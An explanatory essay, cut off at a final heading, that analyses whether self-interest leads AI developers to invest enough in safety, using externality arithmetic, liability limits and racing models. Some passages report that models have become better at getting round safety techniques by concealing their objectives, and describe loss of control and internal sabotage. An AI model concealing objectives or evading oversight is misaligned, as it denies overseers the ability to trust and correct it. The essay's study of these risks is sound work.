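# Can self-interest alone secure safety investment in frontier AI development?

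## The question and the concepts it needs

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. These systems write text and software, answer scientific questions and increasingly carry out long tasks with little supervision. Training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few firms do it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence for governments, finds that a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, underpin products in healthcare, finance and education that reach billions of people.

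These systems can also do harm. Developers can lower the risk by testing a model for longer, paying researchers to find out how it fails, giving up computing power to safeguards, or keeping the model off the market. Safety investment is the money, computing power or staff time that a developer spends, or the delay it accepts, to lower the chance of harm. Slowing, pausing or withholding development or release is called restraint. It is often the form of safety investment that sets a developer back most, because a rival can use the time to advance.

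Would firms and states that pursue only their own interests invest enough in AI safety? One long-standing reason for doubt is that people pay for what benefits themselves, and much of the benefit of safe AI goes to others. But self-interest also gives them reasons to invest, since makers of dangerous products lose customers and face lawsuits, and a large enough disaster would destroy those who caused it too.

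The answer depends on how much common rules or other measures support self-interest. In the simplest version of the question, there are no common rules. Each developer decides alone how much to spend on safety, and its only incentives to spend come from customers, investors, its reputation and fear of its own accidents.

A more generous version lets developers make rules for themselves. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, points to two precedents. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, inspects nuclear plants and spreads good practice, and chemical firms have a programme called Responsible Care. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, perhaps because a government regulator monitors it and can impose real penalties. One expert in *Prioritization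 of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, suggested that AI developers could jointly own an insurance company and police each other through it.

The most generous version adds law, meaning both regulation, which sets requirements in advance, and liability, the duty to compensate victims afterwards. With law included, a "yes" can be trivial, because any profit-seeking firm will invest in safety if the fine for not doing so is high enough. The claim is substantive only if self-interested voters and governments would enact and enforce such a law.

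### Whose self-interest

A firm's self-interest is its profits and survival, a state's is the welfare and security of its own living citizens, and a person's is their own life and income.

The interests of a firm, its government and its employees can conflict in a single decision. Suppose a developer is running out of money, and its new model needs six more months of testing. The firm does best to release at once, since bankruptcy would end it as surely as a disaster would. Its government is responsible for millions of citizens who would suffer from an accident, so it would prefer that the firm wait, unless it fears that a rival state will have such a system first. An engineer at the firm risks losing her salary if the firm waits, but an early release could, in the worst case, lead to an accident that kills her.

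How she weighs the two may depend on her age and health. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supposes that people have on average 40 years left to live. Superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might bring medicine that holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching now rather than never lengthens expected life whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. On the same assumptions, a sick person with ten years left would accept a risk of up to about 99%, and a young person with sixty years left up to about 96%.

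This result depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If success meant 60 years of remaining life instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would fall to one in three. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58 and finds Bostrom's position abhorrent, counts the AI race among the threats to his reaching 65. Concern for one's own survival can therefore be a reason for haste or for delay, depending on what one expects AI to do. It can also diverge from the common good. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should take riskier gambles than humanity should.

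### What counts as enough

Judging whether safety investment is enough requires a benchmark. Economists would use the social optimum, the level a decision-maker would choose if it counted everyone's losses. That decision-maker would keep spending until the next dollar prevented less than a dollar's worth of expected harm. The optimum depends on whether "everyone" means only people now alive or also those who may live later.

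Counting future people can greatly increase the value of reducing extinction risk. If a thousand people will one day live for each person alive now, provided humanity survives, then cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million counts for as much as saving one in a thousand of the living. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that this reasoning goes too far, since it would have governments impose extreme sacrifices on the present generation for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would reject. They also think it is unnecessary, because preventing the deaths of people alive now is enough to justify far more spending than governments now undertake. They argue that a policy on that basis would reduce the risk of extinction or permanent collapse by almost as much.

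That last claim is more plausible for budgets than for delay. Bostrom notes that delaying advanced AI means losing people it might have saved, out of the roughly 170,000 who die every day. In his models that count only people now alive and allow for safety research that makes a later launch less dangerous, the best delay is mostly a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. His earlier work showed that very long delays can be best if future generations count too. So someone who wants developers to stop for fifty years probably must settle which benchmark is right, while someone who thinks they should spend more on testing need not.

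A state's self-interest matches neither benchmark because it leaves out foreigners, so even a government that served its living citizens perfectly could fall short of the optimum for everyone now alive.

### Harms that fall on others

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who causes it. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) gives a simple formula for a firm whose AI system exposes it to security breaches. Let p be the chance of a breach and L the firm's own loss from it. If outsiders lose e dollars for every dollar the firm loses, the expected damage to society is (1 + e)pL, but the firm counts only pL. The firm's internalised share, the fraction of the possible harm it would bear, is 1/(1 + e).

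Suppose L is $100 million, e is 3, and a $2 million safeguard would cut the chance of a breach by one percentage point. The expected benefit is $4 million to society but only $1 million to the firm, so a purely self-interested firm would not buy the safeguard.

The same gap exists between rivals who endanger each other. In Tan's (2025) model, from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a race between two players can ruin both. Each player counts only its own loss, D, out of a combined loss of 2D, so its internalised share is one half. The two players make up the whole of society in this model, and adding billions of bystanders would shrink that share to almost nothing. Bankruptcy also limits the share, as Askell and colleagues point out, because a company cannot pay more than it has. A firm worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage bears at most a tenth of it.

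A company can also fail to capture all the benefits of its safety work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, which build products on it. The supplier may invest too little in safety because the price it receives reflects only part of the gain from that investment.

Some harms from frontier AI fall on the developer's customers. If a coding assistant deletes a customer's files, or a chatbot gives wrong answers to the company that pays for it, the customer can complain, leave or sue. Other harms fall on particular outsiders, such as the victims of sexual images made of them without their consent, which Bengio and colleagues give as an example of a harm that the product's price leaves out.

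The worst harms would affect everyone. Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think this could end in human extinction. Others find such outcomes implausible because they expect AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

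If the pessimists are right, a developer's owners and staff would die with everybody else. Their internalised share of the harm would be minute, which explains why their choices may fall far short of the social optimum. But each of them would still lose everything, and whether they hold back at all depends on how that loss compares with what they hope to gain.

### Public goods and free-riders

A low risk of such a disaster is a public good because everyone benefits from it whether or not they paid for it, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce another's. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, compare it with a stable climate. They contrast public goods with what economists call common-pool resources, such as ocean fish stocks, which are also hard to keep people from using but which each user depletes.

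Both kinds invite free-riding, since developers can benefit from others' safety work without contributing. If one developer publishes a method for making models safer, its competitors can use it without having helped develop it. Some inputs to AI safety, such as computing power and skilled researchers, do not invite free-riding because they are scarce and those who have them can keep them from others. A state with enough at stake may also find it worthwhile to provide a public good whatever others do, a possibility that Blomquist and colleagues raise for the great powers.

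### Two developers and a table

Free-riding and racing both involve actors whose best choice depends on what others choose. Game theorists describe such situations with payoffs and look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no actor can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose two equally strong developers each choose either to invest in safety or to go at full speed. The table gives one developer's expected profit in billions of dollars, and the same figures apply to the other. The columns differ only in the penalty a developer expects for going at full speed.

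| What happens | No penalty | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both invest in safety | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| It invests, its rival speeds | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It speeds, its rival invests | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Both speed | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival is careful, a developer earns 8 by speeding and 6 by being careful. If its rival speeds, it earns 5 by speeding and 1 by being careful. Each developer therefore does better by speeding whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to speed and earn 5, although both would earn 6 if they were careful.

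A penalty of 3 turns this into a coordination game. Care is now the best reply to care (6 against 5), and speed is still the best reply to speed (2 against 1), so there are two equilibria and the outcome depends on trust. Askell and colleagues express the condition using p, the probability that a developer assigns to its rival's cooperating. Care is the better choice if p × 6 + (1 − p) × 1 is greater than p × 5 + (1 − p) × 2, that is, if p exceeds one half. With a penalty of 5, each developer does better by choosing care whatever its rival does, so neither needs to trust the other. For a penalty of any size k the threshold is (4 − k)/2, which means that trust is not enough if the penalty is below 2 and is unnecessary if it is above 4.

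The penalty in the table can come from customers who leave, from fines under an industry's own rules, or from courts and regulators, and these three sources correspond to the three versions of the question. Theorists disagree about whether frontier AI development is a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game, and Tan and others have modelled this formally.

The numbers in the table are the developers' profits and don't measure the public's interest. A price war is also a prisoner's dilemma, for example, but customers gain from it. Conversely, two developers may escape their dilemma and still invest too little in safety, because they will choose the level of investment that suits them. If each would bear a tenth of a possible harm, and they agree to do what is best for them jointly, they will still ignore the four fifths that would fall on others.

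## What a single firm gains by investing in safety

A developer with no rivals would still lose money from accidents, so it should spend on safety until the last dollar saves it one dollar of expected refunds, lawsuits and lost sales. The same rule sets the social optimum, except that the firm counts only its own losses.

Some safety work also earns revenue. Training a coding assistant to follow instructions more exactly makes it both less dangerous and easier to sell. If a dollar spent on such work brings in 60 cents of extra sales, it needs to save the firm only 40 cents in avoided losses to be worth doing. Work that only lowers the chance of a rare disaster brings in no sales, so the avoided losses have to cover its whole cost.

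A company that wants to sell shares to the public must first tell investors, in a prospectus, what could cost them money. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which gives a fair idea of a developer's private reasons for care. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it has little about the risks to everybody else. But the law requires companies to disclose risks to investors, and a self-interested firm would count those same losses. Companies commonly list every risk they can think of, so listing a risk doesn't prove that Anthropic spends money to reduce it.

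### Work that customers pay for

Large customers notice when an AI system fails. More than 11,900 of them each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, and existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Unreliable models would put that growth at risk. Fixing a model after release is also expensive, and Anthropic warned that it may discover a model's abilities only after release and then have to withdraw or retrain it, as The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports. A firm in this position will pay to test its models on ordinary tasks and to make them accurate and obedient, even if nobody there has considered catastrophic risks.

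The same customers have little reason to pay for a test of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. A bank, for example, gains nothing from the test, and the resulting safeguard may annoy a biologist when the model refuses a legitimate question. Askell and colleagues count lost performance among the costs of responsible development, and give the example of a speed limit on self-driving cars.

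Research on getting AI systems to do what people intend improves the product, and it may also lower the chance that people lose control of a powerful system. But customers pay for good behaviour only in the situations they meet. A model that worked faithfully on every ordinary task and misbehaved only when it had a real chance to escape supervision would satisfy them all. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. If so, good everyday behaviour is weak evidence of how a model would behave when it could escape supervision.

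Reputation gives a firm a little more reason to invest in safety, because a bad name can put off buyers whom the product has never failed. Askell and colleagues point out that buyers cannot judge a complex model's safety for themselves, but can learn about it by watching for failures after release. This works for small, frequent failures, but not for a disaster that hasn't happened yet. Buyers therefore reward safety work they can see, such as published test results or a quick response to an incident, and are less likely to reward a six-month investigation whose best outcome is that nothing goes wrong.

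Developers also share a reputation. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports Anthropic's warning that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry. A firm that prevents its own incident therefore protects its rivals too, but it doesn't count that benefit when deciding how much to spend, and its spending doesn't prevent incidents at other firms.

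Some customers penalize a firm for restricting how its models are used. The American government wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, which would have covered mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic refused. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the defence department designated the company a supply-chain risk. Courts have since ruled both for and against the designation. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases.

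### Lawsuits, break-ins, staff and investors

People harmed by a product can sue even if they never bought it. Askell and colleagues give the example of faulty brakes, which endanger pedestrians as well as drivers. A carmaker that expects to compensate injured pedestrians will take care to protect them. An AI developer has most to fear from lawsuits when victims can identify the product and prove what it did, as the family of a child harmed by a chatbot might. This gives it a reason to pay for child protection and filters against abusive images. The threat of lawsuits is much weaker when the harm is spread thinly or has many causes, as with declining trust in what people read online. Future generations, as Askell and colleagues note, cannot penalise a company at all.

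Self-interest supports security more dependably than any other safety investment, because a developer's most valuable property is a set of files that a thief could copy. Anthropic told investors that it has to guard against state-backed hackers and people who take jobs there under false identities, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful model over security concerns.

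The danger can also come from the firm's own AI systems. Nolan reports that Anthropic's models write a growing share of its code and do some of its safety research, so a model that worked against its instructions could sabotage the company. A selfish developer therefore has a private reason to study the behaviour that worries people who fear loss of control. It will stop once its own operations are safe enough for its purposes. If criminals used a stolen model to shut down hospitals abroad, the developer would not count the hospitals' losses. It also gains no security from stopping a paying customer who misuses the model against someone else.

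A firm that neglects safety has to pay more to hire researchers who object to that. Skilled researchers are scarce, and Askell and colleagues observe that technology workers have shown they care a great deal about the social effects of what they build. Suppose a researcher would join a careful developer for $2 million a year but would want $2.5 million from a reckless one. With a hundred such researchers, the careful firm saves $50 million a year, which it can spend on a safety team without spending more overall than the reckless firm. This gives the firm a reason to fund safety work that its staff can see and take pride in, but the saving would not cover the cost of a long delay to a major product, and staff who own shares may not want one.

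Investors supply far larger sums. Anthropic raised over $107 billion around its listing in November 2026, and its shares opened 34% above the issue price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Less than a month earlier, newspapers had reported the extinction warnings in its prospectus. Buyers may have disbelieved the warnings, but someone who believed them could have been just as willing to buy. If a disaster destroyed every company at once, shares in a careful rival would be worth no more than shares in the firm that caused it, so fear of extinction is no reason to prefer one to the other. Investors do have reason to worry about scandals, thefts and fines that would hurt one firm and spare the rest, and they will want audits and internal controls against those.

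Borrowing and long contracts can make restraint harder. Anthropic has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments, the Korea Times reports. Much of its cost is fixed while its revenue depends on use, so slower growth could strain its finances, a risk the company acknowledged, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. On the day of the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the money had only strengthened the company's resolve and promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. But the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had earlier read the prospectus as playing down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety and leaving any slowdown to the industry as a whole. Cash lets a firm wait longer,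 but a self-interested firm will wait only if waiting saves it more than it costs.

### Why the firm's loss has a ceiling

A company cannot pay more in damages than it has, and limited liability stops victims from claiming the rest from its shareholders, who can lose only what they paid for their shares. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay the full award "judgment proof".

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) shows that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause have less incentive to prevent it. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that costs others $100,000 the same as one that costs others $30,000. Shavell also gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets and a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The company may build the plant when it should not, and then spend too little on running it safely. In Shavell's model, a party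 with very few assets takes no care, and above that level care increases with wealth.

The same person has little reason to buy insurance, because seven tenths of the premium for $100,000 of cover would pay for the $70,000 that would otherwise fall on the victims. Shavell finds that only people who dislike risk and have enough to lose will insure, and that they take the right amount of care if the insurer can observe their precautions and price them. An AI developer might not find a policy large enough. Anthropic has warned, according to CBS News, that even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

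### A worked example

Suppose a firm is worth $1 trillion, about half of Anthropic's value when its shares began trading. One of its systems could cause a disaster that would cost people now alive $20 trillion, including the loss of the firm itself. Without safety spending, the chance of disaster is 1%. If the firm spends x billion dollars, the chance falls to 1% × e^(−x/2), so each additional $1.4 billion halves it. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the true ones.

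The socially optimal x minimises x + 200e^(−x/2), where 200 is 1% of the world's loss in billions of dollars. Spending another billion lowers the expected damage by about 100e^(−x/2) billion, which equals the billion spent when x = 2 ln 100, or about 9.2. The firm can lose only $1 trillion, so it minimises x + 10e^(−x/2). Another billion saves it about 5e^(−x/2) billion, so it stops at x = 2 ln 5, or about 3.2. The table gives the results in billions of dollars, and both cost columns include the spending.

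| Safety spending | Chance of disaster | Expected cost to the firm | Expected cost to the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 | 200 |
| 3.2 (the firm's optimum) | 0.2% | 5.2 | 43.2 |
| 9.2 (the social optimum) | 0.01% | 9.3 | 11.2 |

The firm's chosen safety investment leaves twenty times as much risk as the social optimum. Raising that investment from 3.2 to 9.2 would save the world $32 billion but leave the firm about $4 billion worse off.

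The factor of twenty is the world's loss divided by the firm's. Under this formula, the remaining chance of disaster equals $2 billion divided by whatever loss the decision-maker counts, so a firm worth $2 trillion would leave a 0.1% chance. The starting risk doesn't affect that result unless it is so low that the firm spends nothing. If the chance of disaster began at 0.1%, the first billion dollars would reduce the expected loss of the firm in the example by less than half a billion, so it would spend nothing, while the socially optimal spending would still be $4.6 billion.

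The gap also depends on how quickly safety spending reduces risk. Suppose the chance were 1% divided by (1 + x), so that each halving cost twice as much as the one before. The social optimum would then be $13.1 billion and the firm would spend $2.2 billion, but this would leave only about four and a half times as much risk as the social optimum. Extra sales could also narrow the gap, but in the original example the firm would spend $9.2 billion only if each dollar of safety spending brought in 95 cents of extra revenue.

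Under a negligence rule, a party that has taken proper care owes nothing. Shavell found that such a rule can lead even parties who could not pay in full for the harm they cause to take proper care. Suppose courts required $9.2 billion in safety spending, and the disaster could hurt the firm only through lawsuits. The firm would ignore this standard, because spending $3.2 billion and risking ruin has an expected cost of $5.2 billion. It would prefer to comply only if it were worth more than about $7.4 trillion.

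The limit on the firm's loss also affects whether it releases the system at all. Shavell (2005) finds that people engage in harmful activities too often when they could cause more harm than they can pay for. In the example, the firm profits from release if it expects to earn more than $5.2 billion, though the expected cost to the world is $43.2 billion. Release may still be right if customers gain enough from the system, but the firm has no need to find out whether they do.

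### If the owners would die too

Bankruptcy law would not protect executives from an extinction-level disaster, but it would still limit their losses in lesser ones. An epidemic or a long power failure could cost $20 trillion and leave nearly all of the firm's owners alive.

Personal danger doesn't always make people cautious. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, yet he runs a company that builds AI. His estimate is about AI in general, and he may think his company makes the outcome better. He may also expect great benefits. At the listing, he spoke of losing his father to a disease that later became curable, and of what AI could do for medicine. Bostrom's calculation showed that someone who hopes for a much longer life may accept a large risk of death to get it.

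The people in charge may also spend on safety because they want to stay alive. The Korea Times reports that Anthropic's seven founders own about a tenth of the company, and Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) adds that public shareholders have no say in how they run it. Suppose the firm in the example has seven founders in the same position, who would together pay $100 million to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, which values their lives at $100 billion in total. Since they own a tenth of the firm, each dollar it spends on safety costs them ten cents, so they will choose as if the firm had another $1 trillion to lose. They will spend $4.6 billion and leave a 0.1% chance of disaster, half what it would be if they did not fear for their own lives.

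Extinction would cost far more than $20 trillion, however. If each of roughly 8 billion people counts for only $1 million, much less than rich countries assume when they plan safer roads, the loss is $8,000 trillion. The social optimum is then about $21 billion of safety spending, which leaves a one in four million chance of extinction. The founders would leave a risk 4,000 times as high. Askell and colleagues note that a company that would itself suffer in a disaster takes some of the harm into account, but may still give it too little weight. To spend the $21 billion for their own sakes, the founders would have to value their seven lives at about $800 trillion.

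## How competition lowers safety spending

The firm in the last example had no rivals. It spent $3.2 billion on safety and cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.2%. Suppose it is now racing another developer for a market worth $500 billion, and each billion dollars of safety work delays its release enough to lower its chance of winning that market by 0.2 percentage points. Each billion then costs the firm $2 billion, because it also loses $1 billion in expected winnings. It therefore spends only $1.8 billion, which leaves a 0.4% chance of disaster, twice as high as before. If each billion lowered its chance of winning by 0.8 points instead, it would spend nothing on safety.

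Researchers need time to find out how a model fails, retrain it and test it again. A firm that delays a release for this work loses some months of sales. If it has rivals, it may also lose customers for good, because they may settle with whichever firm releases first.

A firm that cuts safety also puts pressure on its rival to do the same. If one of two equal developers skips a month of testing, its rival falls a month behind and can catch up by skipping a month too, which leaves neither ahead and both products less safe. A rival's carelessness also makes a firm's own safety work less valuable to it. If there is a 10% chance that the rival's system will destroy both firms, the firm can expect to lose a tenth of what its safety work protects, so each dollar it spends on that work is worth a tenth less to it.

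### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

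A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with e = 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The value of e is close to 1 for a company that would go bankrupt if it lost, but it should be much lower for the company's owners and staff, since they would lose money and not their lives.

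μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 10, teams' capabilities usually differ by several points, and a team gains only one point by giving up all its precautions. If μ is 0.5, a team that gives up all its precautions always beats a completely safe rival.

Suppose two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 both start with complete safety, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. A team that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by one point, which adds 0.01 to its expected payoff. It would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds a one-point risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. Both teams therefore cut safety. As they do, winning becomes worth less because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. Neither team gains from cutting further once safety reaches one half, at which point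 half of all such races end in disaster.

In general, each team chooses complete safety if μ is at least en. Otherwise, each chooses s = μ/(en), and the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). Safety's only drawback in this model is that it lowers a team's chance of winning, and a disaster hurts the winner as much as anyone else. A team with no rivals would therefore choose complete safety, so all the risk comes from competition.

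### What rivals know about each other

The result changes if teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose the leading team has a capability of 0.8, the second team has 0.5, and e = 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by cutting its own to just under 0.2, which would give it nearly a 20% chance of success instead of certain defeat. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.3. The second team could then compete only by taking no precautions at all, which would guarantee a disaster. The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, so with e = 0.5 it would be 0.6.

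The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals'. A team that doesn't know it is weak has less reason to gamble, and a team that doesn't know its rival is close feels less pressure. Extra teams raise the risk in every column, but they can lower it when skill matters much more and each team knows only its own strength. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams gamble in that case and a weak team is less likely to win against four others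 than against one.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) qualifies the finding about information. In its model of states racing for a dangerous military technology, states that learn about their rivals compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but cut safety further if they discover that they are close. Races in the model are also usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

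Reducing enmity lowers the risk in every case. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a contract in which firms promise to give away part of any enormous profit from AI, so that losing matters less. In the two-team race where everyone knows everything, with e = 1 and μ = 1, if the winner gives half of its prize to good causes and the firms find this one fifth as bad as a disaster, the paper's equations imply that the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 45% and each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.17 to 0.36. Purely selfish firms would sign, provided that every rival signed and they trusted the winner to pay. That trust is the weak point, because a firm that had won such a race might be powerful enough to ignore its promise.

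These arguments assume that people in a race behave roughly as the theory predicts. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested this with real players. In a two-player game, unsafe moves brought a higher immediate payoff and faster progress, but made the player more likely to suffer a setback after winning or drawing. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so nobody knew how long the race would be. Players took risks when they fell behind. But only the player who took the risk could suffer the setback, so the experiment does not show how people behave when their gamble could also ruin their rival.

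### Dividing resources between speed and safety

Real developers also use computing power and staff for safety that they could use to move faster. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this choice. In the model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that can perform a wide range of mental tasks at or above human level. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of being first, while spending on safety lowers the chance that AGI, once it arrives, ends in an existential catastrophe, which the model calls doom.

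When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of doom rises. Suppose a firm's chance of being first equals its share of all spending on speed, and the industry spends $50 billion on speed in total. With n equal firms, another billion raises a firm's chance by about (1 − 1/n)/50. A single firm gains nothing, since it is bound to be first, but each firm gains 1 percentage point when there are two, 1.6 when there are five and 1.8 when there are ten. Each firm weighs this gain against the extra danger, so a larger gain leads it to put a larger share of its resources into speed.

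Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size, above which a firm expects to lose rather than gain from achieving AGI but races anyway. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to the winner, each firm would lose 1,000 from doom, and the chance of doom is 5% plus one percentage point for every firm in the race. With four firms, the chance of doom is 9% and the winner expects 0.91 × 100 − 0.09 × 1,000 = 1. With five firms, the chance is 10% and the winner expects −10, so even the winner would prefer that nobody built AGI.

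But a firm can't solve its problem by leaving the race. If one of the five leaves, the other four continue with a 9% risk of doom, and the firm that left expects to lose 90. If it stays, it expects to lose only 82, because it has a one-in-five chance of a prize worth 90 on average. So all five stay, although they would all be better off if none of them raced. A firm would leave only if doing so cut the risk by more than about 1.8 percentage points.

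According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, their model helps explain why some AI leaders warn about AI while pushing hard to develop it. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had made enough progress on alignment and monitoring to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Days earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. The warning and the release fit Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda's model, but they would also fit a company whose leaders thought they were safer than their rivals.

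Firms in this position have a selfish reason to want rules that bind everyone. They may also gain by restraining themselves first. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors respond by slowing down, and all of them can end up better off. A rival has no reason to slow down if it expects the firm to drop the commitment as soon as the rival catches up.

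The other policy results depend on the number of firms. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical market size, it also makes AGI safer because firms put some of the extra resources into safety, but above that size it makes AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous if there are only a few developers. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A public project that put safety ahead of speed could also help, partly because private firms would respond by being more cautious.

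### Whether more rivals make it worse

In the model in Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but past some unknown point they trigger a catastrophe for everyone. The risk depends only on the loosest restrictions, so a player with tighter ones gives up strength without making the world safer. It therefore loosens them until it matches the others. In equilibrium all players choose the same level, which depends only on the most eager player's preferences.

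Let π be the value that this player places on winning, as a fraction of what it would lose in a catastrophe, and let α measure how decisive a technical advantage is. In a simple case where risk rises in proportion to looseness, the safest equilibrium with N players has a catastrophe probability of

1 / (1 + [N²/(N − 1)] × [(1 + π/N)/(απ)]).

Suppose π = 0.1, so each player fears catastrophe ten times as much as it values victory. If α = 3, a system 10% stronger than its only rival wins 57% of the time. Two players then accept a 6.7% chance of catastrophe, and five players accept 4.5%. If α = 30, the stronger system wins 95% of the time, and the risk is 42% with two players and 32% with five.

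In Polborn's model, more rivals lower the risk because each player has less influence over its chance of winning, while the harm it would suffer in a catastrophe hardly changes. As Polborn puts it, "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die". Under the rule in the previous example, an extra billion dollars became more valuable as firms multiplied because they split the same industry budget, so each spent little on speed. In Polborn's model, each newcomer instead brings its own full-strength technology. Which assumption fits frontier AI depends on whether a new developer takes chips and researchers from existing ones or attracts resources that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

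In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan also finds that more developers mean more risk in the calibrated cases. Gan separates two reasons for racing, the contest for the prize and the externality from the first section, where each developer counts only part of the danger that its speed adds. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing developers get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance of catastrophe. The contest accounts for about 65% of this gap in risk, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is only 25%.

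These shares are less certain than they look, because Gan assumes how fast the developers race and then sets the strength of the contest to explain whatever the other forces cannot. The comparison between slowing down and spending more does not depend on these shares. If every developer raised the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5% to 25% without agreeing to slow down, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%. Gan also finds that one developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, since its rivals slow down only partly in response. This is compatible with the optimism about commitment in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, because a small reduction in risk can still leave every firm better off. Rivals may respond more strongly if they can watch each other and stop in response, as in the model by Fudenberg and Koh.

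In principle, full openness would remove both reasons for racing. If every developer published each discovery immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger that its own research added, since that research would advance every system equally. In Gan's model, developers then slow to the pace of the common rule. But real developers publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals read what they publish.

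### The least worried developer decides

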